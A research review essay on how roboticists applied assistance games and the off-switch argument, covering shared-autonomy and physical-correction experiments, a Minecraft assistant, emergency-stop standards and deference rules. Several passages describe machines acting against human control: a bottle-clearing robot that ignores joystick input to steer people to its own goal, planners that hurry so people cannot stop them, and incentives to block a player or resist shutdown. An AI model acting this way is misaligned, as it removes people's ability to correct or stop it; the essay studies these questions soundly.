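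People's ratings depended on whether they had experienced a collision, not on which version they had worked with. Twelve of the 26 people had a collision with the fixed order, eight with the version that committed itself and none with the hindsight version. This is good evidence that a robot can adapt when people change their plans, but not evidence about correction, because a person who wanted HERB to stamp a different box could not tell it to.

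### Teaching an arm by pushing it

Losey and colleagues tested learning from correction much more directly. They compared two versions of a seven-jointed JACO2 arm. Both yielded to a push in the same way, through the same controller, but only one also learned from the push, so any difference between them must come from learning.

Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, worked with both versions on three tasks. In each task, the arm had the wrong objective for carrying a cup, so it let the cup tilt, carried it too high above a table, or moved it over a laptop. The researchers first showed people the path the arm should follow, then asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little interaction as possible. Each attempt lasted 15 seconds, and people made two attempts at every task with each version.

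When the arm learned, people pushed it for less time and with less total force, and it kept closer to the right behaviour (p < 0.0001 for all three). The survey differences were large for such a small group:

| Rating out of 7 (higher is better) | Arm that only yields | Arm that also learns |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
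| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

People did not find the learning arm more predictable. One person said that after a hard enough push it "would seem to fall into another mode" and do the task correctly. A change in the arm's weights would look much like this to the person pushing it, which suggests that people could teach the arm without knowing what they had taught it.

The experiment shows convincingly that people benefit when a robot learns from their corrections, but the conditions were favourable. In each task the arm took only two features into account, the length of its path and the one feature it was getting wrong, so there was little chance of misinterpreting a push. The researchers also chose the objective, which let them measure success precisely but meant that participants weren't correcting the arm to suit their own preferences.

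A further experiment with 12 people made the pushes more ambiguous. The arm's objective now included the length of its path, its distance from the table and the angle of the cup. The researchers compared their original learning rule with the variant that updates only one weight after each push. When both the distance and the angle were wrong, the arm that updated one weight at a time ended with a more accurate objective (p < 0.0001). When only the distance was wrong, it was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but learned the distance less accurately (p < 0.001).

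In both tasks, updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo what the arm had learned. But people pushed for about as long and as hard with either version, and the paths the arm followed were about equally good overall. The researchers had told people how each version learned, which may have influenced their answers.

A correction can itself be a mistake, but a robot that learns the wrong thing from a push is still correctable if the next push can reverse it. It was therefore useful to survey participants about how hard it was to reverse such mistakes. Their answers did not differ significantly between the versions. Being able to undo a mistake is a modest, practical way to keep correction possible, though the arm's objective gave no weight to it.

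### A push the robot cannot explain

Both experiments assumed that the robot's model included every feature people cared about. Andreea Bobu and colleagues studied physical corrections when the model lacks some of those features. In an invented example, a robot arm's model includes the height and angle of the cup it is carrying, but not the cat asleep on the table. Someone pushes the arm away from the cat, which also raises the cup. If the arm treats every push as evidence about the features in its model, it will infer that the person wants cups carried higher and will carry the next one too high, even if the cat has left.

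In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot checks how well any objective it knows could explain the push. If none explains it well, the robot lowers its confidence and learns less from the push. For instance, if the push would normally change the weight on height by 0.3 and the robot scales that change down to a tenth of its size, the weight changes by only 0.03.

This is caution in learning more than deference. The robot avoids learning the wrong lesson from the push without learning the right one, so once the person lets go, the arm returns to almost the same path towards the cat and the person has to push it again. They can do this because the arm is compliant, not because the robot has inferred that they know something it doesn't. A more deferential robot would treat a push it couldn't explain as a reason to slow down or hand over control.

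A robot may also be unable to explain a push because the person was clumsy or because its own list of features is incomplete. In both cases, it should learn less from the push. But in the off-switch game, a person's clumsiness gives the robot less reason to wait for their decision, whereas a gap in the robot's own knowledge should give it more. A confidence estimate that doesn't separate the two causes is enough to keep the push from distorting the robot's weights, but not to determine whether the robot or the person should decide.

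### When the robot thinks it knows better

The robots described so far try to find out what people want. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a robot that is given the best goal in advance and tries to steer the person towards it. The paper's reason is that people sometimes choose badly, for example by grasping an object where it will slip or stacking something heavy on something fragile.

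In the model, each person has an adaptability, α, the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal after seeing the robot pursue it. The robot starts with uncertain estimates of both the person's goal and their adaptability, and updates them from the person's joystick input. If it heads for the right-hand bottle on a table and the person keeps steering left, it lowers its estimate of that person's adaptability.

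The robot earns 11 points for reaching the better goal and 10 for reaching the other. It loses 0.32 points at each step where it appears to be pursuing a different goal from the person's. If the person never gives in, the robot loses 0.96 points over three such steps, just under the extra point that the better goal is worth. A fourth step brings the loss to 1.28, so the robot does better to go along with the person. This calculation ignores some details, such as a smaller penalty while the person can't yet tell where the robot is heading.

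Nikolaidis and colleagues explain that without the penalty for conflict, a robot that maximised task performance would always go to its own goal and ignore the joystick. In their model, the joystick does not move the arm directly, so disagreement does not slow the task. The robot gives way because its designers penalised conflict to preserve people's trust.

This is nearly the reverse of the off-switch argument, in which the robot treats a person's objection as evidence that its plan may be bad. Here, the robot learns from an objection which bottle the person is aiming for and how stubborn they are, but not which bottle is better. Insisting works because it makes the robot's preferred goal no longer worth pursuing, however good the person's reasons are.

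In the experiment, 51 people each used one of three versions of the robot to clear two bottles from a table, three times. Each person said which bottle they wanted the robot to pick up first, and the researchers then defined the other bottle as the better goal. One version always went to the bottle the person chose, one always went to the better one, and the adaptive version used the model.

Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, nine guided it to its preferred bottle on their last attempt, and 12 did so at least once. Only two of the 17 people whose robot always followed them ever changed bottles, so the adaptive robot's behaviour must have caused most of the switching. Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, which was higher than trust in the robot that always went to its own bottle (p = 0.010) and not significantly different from trust in the robot that always followed the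 person.

Nikolaidis and colleagues see this as a good balance between performance and trust, and it is if the robot knows that one bottle is too heavy to lift. But in the experiment, the robot's bottle was better only because the researchers had assigned it an extra point. People gave up their choice for no real advantage, and their trust in the robot did not fall measurably. A robot that was wrong about the bottles could presumably have changed their choice just as easily.

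Another weakness in the comparison of trust is that the researchers warned only some people that the robot might not follow their inputs. They warned those with the adaptive robot or the one that always followed. People whose robot never followed them got no warning, which may by itself have lowered their trust.

In simulations, the robot sometimes finished at its preferred bottle even when the user never adapted. Such a user might begin by moving straight ahead, which gave no indication of which bottle they wanted. By the time the robot had inferred that the user would not adapt, it was so close to its preferred bottle that it carried on.

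### Learning from one broken block

The Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues concerns a software assistant, not a robot, but it comes from the same line of research. Its game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The player sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant sees only the blocks and what the player does. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. The player and the assistant each have over 20,000 conceivable actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. Both gain a point when either one places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point when either does it wrongly.

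The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned from the rewards to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each position and what the player will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues adapted the search from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. The network predicts the house again after each simulated player action, so the search can take into account what the assistant will learn from the player later, which the shortcut used for the joystick arm could not do.

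An assistant that trains by trial and error needs a lot of practice, so the researchers built simulated players from 18 recorded building sessions by five people. A player that only imitated these people placed or removed about 200 blocks when building alone and finished 71% of the house. With the assistant, the player placed or removed 158 blocks, and together they finished 80%. The assistant built 27% of the house.

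A more realistic simulated player combined imitation with planning. It completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. The assistant cut this player's actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained to imitate a human helper, cut them only to 241. Many chatbots are trained in a similar way at an early stage.

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people to build with the assistants. Each person built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. People did not know which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and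 4.0 for the human.

Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. The game's scoring explains why breaking one block was enough to correct a wall that was too high. Removing a block earns a point if the block doesn't belong to the house and loses a point if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant assigns a 70% probability to the top row belonging to the house. Removing a block from that row would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the assistant leaves the row alone. If the player breaks one block and the probability for the neighbouring blocks falls to 20%, removing each of them would earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, so the assistant removes them.

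This kind of learning from correction is more impressive than learning the weight of a single feature, because the assistant has to work out which other situations the correction applies to. But the evidence for it consists of examples and participants' comments. The study counted people's actions, but not their corrections or how many of those the assistant misunderstood.

One of the researchers' failed attempts is relevant to whether an assistant would accept correction. They tried to make PPO's learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might have a reason to stop the player from acting so that it could take those actions instead. A shared reward removes that reason, since a correct block earns the same reward whoever places it. But an assistant with a shared reward would still have a reason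 to prevent actions that it wrongly believed were mistakes.

### What time, effort and satisfaction reward

Researchers usually judge assistance by how long a task takes, how much effort it takes from the person and how satisfied the person is. They measured effort by joystick movement, the force of people's pushes or the number of blocks a player placed and removed. On all of these measures, a correction counts against the robot. This usually makes sense, because a robot that understands people well needs less correcting, but a robot that people could not correct would also do well.

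Full autonomy in the feeding experiment shows how this can happen. It was the fastest method and required no joystick movement, because the joystick had no effect. Its success rate was also respectable, but this was the only method for which the researchers didn't ask people to name the bite they wanted, so the rate could not be used to tell whether the robot had served the wrong food. The problem appeared in the comments, where one person complained that the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

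Ratings can capture some of what measures of time and effort miss, but they can also be misleading. In both joystick experiments, people felt less in control with the hindsight method, although it made them faster. In the bottle experiment, however, people's trust did not differ significantly between a robot that followed them and one that often changed their minds. In the feeding experiment, people blamed the robot when full autonomy failed, but Javdani and colleagues found that they did not blame the algorithm when they shared control with it, even if it had lined up the fork wrongly. Sharing control may make people more forgiving of a machine's mistakes, and therefore less likely to report that it resisted them.

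The experiments also differ in how much the machine could do to avoid correction.

| Experiment | Sense of accepting correction it could detect | Could the machine avoid correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping and feeding, Javdani and colleagues | Learning which object the person wanted, and yielding by design | It could steer against the person but not disconnect the joystick |
| Gift wrapping, Javdani and colleagues | None, only adapting to a change of plan | People had no way to correct it |
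| Carrying a cup, Losey and colleagues | Learning, including whether people could undo a wrong lesson | No, the arm always gave way |
| Clearing bottles, Nikolaidis and colleagues | Yielding because of a penalty that the designers set | It could ignore the joystick, and sometimes did |
| Building in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues | Learning | It could rebuild what the player had broken, but the study did not count this |

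The bottle experiment was the only one in which a machine's planner explicitly weighed whether to go along with an objection. Even that robot could not stop the person from objecting again during the task. No machine in the seven experiments had an option comparable to disabling its off switch, so the results neither confirm nor refute the prediction that an uncertain robot would leave the switch alone.

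All these sessions were also short. Someone who uses an assistive arm for years may eventually stop correcting it if it keeps returning to the wrong place. The arm's records would then show less joystick movement and fewer corrections, just as they would if the arm had learned what the person wanted.

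## Was the narrower use healthy or a loss?

No one appears to have argued in print that robotics was right or wrong to use assistance games mainly for guessing people's goals. The people who built the framework have said a lot about its purpose, but their views don't all support the same answer.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of both 2016 papers, described assistance games mainly as an analytical tool in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, a fellow student of Stuart Russell's. They help designers see what can go wrong when people try to tell a machine what they want, but they aren't a method for building the machine. Hadfield-Menell did not claim that designing today's systems as solutions to assistance games would meaningfully reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Inference methods could not yet track the kinds of uncertainty that a machine powerful enough to be dangerous would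 need.

If so, roboticists who left out the off-switch argument gave up little protection against the danger that inspired it. But Hadfield-Menell also hoped for short-term benefits. Academic researchers collect their training data, stop, and run a test, whereas companies keep adjusting a system after its release. Hadfield-Menell expected assistance games to build this continuing oversight into the mathematics. The planners for the joystick arm and the physical-correction arm leave that oversight out, since both plan as if no more input will come.

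In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that a machine would let people switch it off because it is uncertain about their preferences, so for him the two uses belong together. Rohin Shah and co-workers argued in 2020 that assistance has advantages over learning a reward first and then maximising it. The advantages they describe are mostly practical, such as asking only the questions whose answers will matter. Neither work evaluates how roboticists used the framework, so the case for each side has to come from the results.

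### What an emergency stop covers

The simplest defence of the narrower use is that a robot with a stop button doesn't need a reason to leave the button alone. Industrial practice supports this, because the emergency stops it relies on work regardless of what the robot believes about anybody's objective. ISO 13850, which covers emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function. ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, requires an emergency stop that takes precedence over the robot's other controls and removes power from its motors. The stop stays in force until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not set the robot moving again.

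Carey reached a similar view from theory. Designers will need many heuristics and approximations. The off-switch theorems apply only if these are free of bugs and let the robot learn whatever matters in every future situation. Unless designers can achieve all that, Carey concludes, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

But a stop button is less useful to people who use assistive robots than to factory workers. Someone who has a robot arm on their wheelchair because they cannot move their own arms may be unable to reach the button or press it in time. Stopping the arm also doesn't correct its objective, so if the objective was wrong before the stop, it will still be wrong after the reset.

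Stopping can do harm as well. The off-switch game gives it a value of zero, which suits a robot that hasn't started yet. But stopping isn't harmless for a robot holding hot soup over someone's lap, or for a two-legged robot that falls over without power. In the invented example in which an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, waiting for a faultless person was worth 6. If stopping is worth −5 instead of zero, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. Acting at once is still worth 2, so the advantage of waiting falls by half, from 4 to 2. To stop safely, such a robot needs software that puts down the soup or lowers the robot to the ground, and then the stop is no longer independent of the robot's programming.

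### Speed and the chance to object

Even a perfect stop button works only if the person has time to press it. If that takes a second, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 25 centimetres first, and one moving at a metre a second travels a metre. The robot's planner may well set that speed, and it may also determine whether the robot stays in view and when it does something irreversible, such as pouring. These decisions can make the button useless even if the robot never tampers with it.

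The approximations in robot planners could do damage here. Suppose the robot in the same example can go slowly, so that the person can stop it, or hurry, which saves time worth 1 point but leaves the person no chance to react. If the person makes no mistakes, going slowly is worth 6 and hurrying is worth 2 + 1 = 3, so an exact planner goes slowly. A QMDP planner scores each action as if the robot will learn after its next step whether the plan is bad, and will turn back by itself if it is. It scores hurrying at 6 + 1 = 7 and going slowly at 6, so it hurries.

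Designers can set a speed limit so that a robot doesn't move too fast for someone to stop it, and many robots that share a space with people slow down or stop when someone comes near. These limits protect people from collisions but not from getting the wrong meal, and they don't depend on how sure the robot is of its objective. The stop button is therefore a good defence of the narrower use when a slow arm works beside someone who can easily stop it, but a poor one when the robot is fast or out of sight. A planner that hurries has much the same effect as Carey's faulty machine, which took a path around its button, though that fault seems far-fetched in a robot arm.

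### The cost of exact planning

Roboticists can also argue that they had no choice. Even if the planner treats the person as part of the environment and nothing happens by chance, deciding whether an assistant can reach a given level of performance is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for such problems.

Later work has raised the limit but not removed it. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant handles vastly more possible goals than its predecessors, but it relies on approximate search. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method is exact, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of moves for one player times the number for the other. With 10 goals and 20 moves each, that is about 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 steps, which takes a computer almost no time. However, the method can solve only a narrow class of games.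 It first checks whether a game belongs to that class and reports failure if it doesn't.

Besides giving efficient algorithms, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning the best assistance over many rounds in an adaptive setting, where what comes next can depend on what came before. Someone who lives with a robot for years, and whose habits change because of it, is probably closer to this adaptive setting.

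All this is a good reason not to plan exactly, but a weaker reason to leave out the off-switch comparison, which needs only the five numbers that Wängberg and colleagues identified. A feeding robot with three bites on its list could estimate those numbers at every step and slow down whenever the comparison favoured waiting. The calculation would be trivial, but it would be harder to estimate how often the user makes mistakes and how likely it is that the right bite isn't on the list.

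### What small problems revealed

Narrow problems gave researchers something to measure. They can time how long people push a robot's arm, but they can't easily test whether a robot would leave its off switch alone if it has no way of reaching the switch. The same experiments showed where the robots' models were wrong, as with the fork that kept returning to the wrong spot. Such findings are also useful to defenders of the off-switch argument, because the argument depends on a correct model.

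Hadfield-Menell now also emphasizes the problem of wrong models, especially those with missing features. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that many of the failures theorists worry about come from features the designers left out, and that some of these failures have already happened. For example, a social network can measure how much people use it but not how much they regret using it. Companies take a long time to discover such a gap and then to fill it.

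In the 2021 thesis, Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of what people want leads to arbitrarily large losses for them. This happens because the things in the description compete for resources with the things left out. For example, a household robot might be able to clean six rooms noisily in an hour, or four rooms quietly. If its reward counts only clean rooms, it will always clean noisily, however much the people in the house want to sleep.

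One remedy in the thesis is to keep updating the robot's incentives as it works. This gives designers a reason to keep correction possible whether or not the robot is uncertain about which of its listed objectives is right, because they know the list is incomplete even if the robot treats it as complete.

Simulation and theory, as well as robotics, helped expose the problem. In 2017, Milli and colleagues described missing features and Carey described a sign error. Robots are still poor at diagnosing the problem. When Filan asked whether a machine could tell a person making a mistake from one responding to something the machine can't represent, Hadfield-Menell answered that in some cases it could not, because the same behaviour fits both explanations. The confidence check that Andreea Bobu and colleagues built has the same limit.

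Doubt about the objective can be useful even when nobody is there to correct the robot. Hadfield-Menell described a method called inverse reward design, in which the robot treats its reward function only as evidence of what its designer wanted. In the example, a designer tests a robot in a park with dirt paths, grass and pots of gold. The robot then goes to work in Hawaii, where there is lava. The park had none, so the designer could have given lava any value without seeing a difference in the robot's behaviour there. The robot should therefore distrust whatever value its reward function gives lava.

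In an invented example, crossing the lava saves time worth 2 points, and the lava itself is worth either +20 or −20 with equal probability. A robot that maximises its average reward crosses, because the expected gain is 2 points. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around, because crossing could lose it 18 points.

Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at cautious planning of this kind failed. Adding the same constant to every reward in a reward function doesn't change what a person would do, so the robot can't learn that constant from watching people. When the planner searched for the worst case, these arbitrary constants often decided which reward function looked worst. To fix this, Hadfield-Menell had to pick an outcome on which all the reward functions agreed, and that choice determined what the robot would fall back on when it was very unsure. Hadfield-Menell said that if you want a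 robot to do something different when it doesn't know what to do, "you have to say what to do in that case".

This counts in favour of the narrower use because it shows that doubt about the objective can prevent harm without an off switch. It also shows that doubt alone doesn't produce a safe default, so somebody has to choose one, just as they would have to install a stop button.

### A reassuring name

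Readers may also trust a system because of the framework's reputation for safety, even when the system itself doesn't justify that trust. Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games remove incentives for deception, but the assistant they built only approximately solves such a game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe their robot as corrigible and call this a key requirement for long-term safety. Nobody in their game can shut the robot down, though a reader who knows the word from Soares and colleagues might expect that.

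Even a guarantee that holds may cover less than it seems to. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of a person who moves through a maze while a robot watches. The person could solve the maze, and the robot could learn roughly what they wanted. Or the two could agree on a code in which each left or right turn stands for a binary digit, letting the person spell out their preferences in as much detail as they liked. The code is better in theory, but if the robot reads it slightly differently from how the person meant it, there is no limit to how badly the robot may do. With some codes, it could pursue the opposite of what the person wants. Solving the maze is much less vulnerable to such misreadings, because it relies only on people tending to do what they want.

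There is no well-known case of someone trusting a robot too far because of the name "assistance game", and the robotics papers generally define their terms. Hadfield-Menell's warning against treating the framework as a recipe also applies to anyone who takes the label as a guarantee. So far, the worry is a reason for careful wording more than evidence that the narrower use did harm.

### Counting corrections as failures

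Some researchers reduce the robot's reward when the person has to make an effort, which weakens its incentive to defer. If the robot loses c points each time it asks the person to decide, that incentive falls by c. In the running example with a faultless person, the incentive was 4 for a robot that was 60% sure and 1 for one that was 90% sure. With a penalty of 2, the first robot still has a reason to wait, but the second acts alone.

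Hadfield-Menell gives a good reason to accept some penalty. Working out what you want takes time and can be psychologically taxing, so even an ideal assistant would not try to learn all of its user's preferences. A robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would leave every decision to its user and save them hardly any work.

The objection is stronger against a reward that counts only the corrections people make, because such a reward scores a robot that is hard to interrupt as highly as one that understands people well. Leaving out a separate term for the person's control, like the one Du and colleagues added, was an avoidable loss. Such a term would let designers penalize the effort of correcting a robot without rewarding the robot for making correction difficult.

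### Robots without a list of goals

These arguments concern robots that have an explicit model of what the user might want, which many newer robots lack. Their controllers are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One example is π0.5, which Physical Intelligence published in 2025. Told to clean a kitchen, it first puts a smaller step into words, such as picking up a plate, and then generates a short sequence of arm movements. It learned largely from recordings of people operating robots, along with images and text from the web. Other vision-language-action models from 2025 include NVIDIA's GR00T N1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics.

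The published designs for these models don't include a probability distribution over the user's possible objectives. A model of this kind can still vary its movements: if someone asks for "the cup" and there are two on the table, it may reach for one on the first attempt and the other on the second. But this variation doesn't give the robot an estimate of what it would gain by asking. It generates one movement and carries it out. These designs therefore contain no incentive to defer that an approximation could remove.

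Such robots can still learn from correction. Later in 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a successor, π*0.6, partly on recordings of human operators taking over when the robot went wrong. The training treats the operators' movements as good and doesn't estimate how often operators err. The company applies these corrections by retraining the model, whereas Losey and colleagues' robot arm learned from a push while the person was still beside it.

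Engineers can also use a separate statistical method to determine when a robot is unsure. In 2023, Allen Ren and co-workers had a language model propose several possible next steps for a robot, then used a method called conformal prediction to discard the unlikely ones. If more than one step remained, the robot asked the person to choose. The designer sets how often the robot must get the task right, and a stricter setting makes it ask more often. As in the off-switch game, the robot seeks the person's decision because it is unsure, but it assumes the answer will be right.

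The narrower use of assistance games looks less like a loss when compared with π0.5. Robots that infer goals at least keep an estimate of what the person wants, and a designer can still use that estimate to calculate whether the robot should wait.

### Deference by rule

The alternative to having a machine calculate whether to defer is to require deference whatever it believes. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of rules for its own AI models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft should guide development in 2027 and beyond. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models. THE Journal reported that month that the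 draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

A model that followed this code would accept shutdown even if it was certain of its objective. In that respect, the code resembles an emergency stop. But an emergency stop cuts the power, whereas the code works only if Microsoft succeeds in training its models to follow it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers a mathematical version of such a rule. The machine's reward has five parts. In order of priority, they are deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In the one-step game, the deference part is +1 if the machine waits for the person and −1 if it acts without asking. Suppose the machine can gain or lose at most 10 points on the task, so its best and worst results differ by 20. If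 the designer multiplies the deference part by 11, waiting earns 22 more deference points than acting, which is more than the 20 points at stake in the task. If we ignore the other three parts, the machine then waits no matter how confident it is or how often the person errs.

A machine that always waits for a person's decision would also wait for a toddler's in a self-driving car. The paper proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent. A machine can defer perfectly and still leave people worse off, or it can benefit them while resisting shutdown. To guarantee a benefit, the paper assumes that the person always stops the machine when going ahead would be worse, and that shutting down does no harm on average. The second assumption might not hold for a robot holding hot soup.

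Hadfield-Menell told Filan that some settings call for a strict off switch, some for a soft one that the machine may overrule, and some for none. The choice depends largely on how well the designers have identified the features that matter. If they have done this well, the machine can weigh the person's instruction against its own judgement. Hadfield-Menell thinks self-driving cars roughly fit this case, since a passenger who suddenly has to take over may drive worse than the car. If the designers are much less sure of the features, the machine should defer, at least for a long initial period.

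By that standard, most assistive arms should defer by design, as they already do. Their lists of features are short and probably incomplete, so a compliant arm and a stop button are safer than a calculation that assumes the list is complete. The narrower use was healthy for these machines. It becomes a loss when a planner also sets the robot's speed, and therefore how long the person has to object, but assigns no value to that time.
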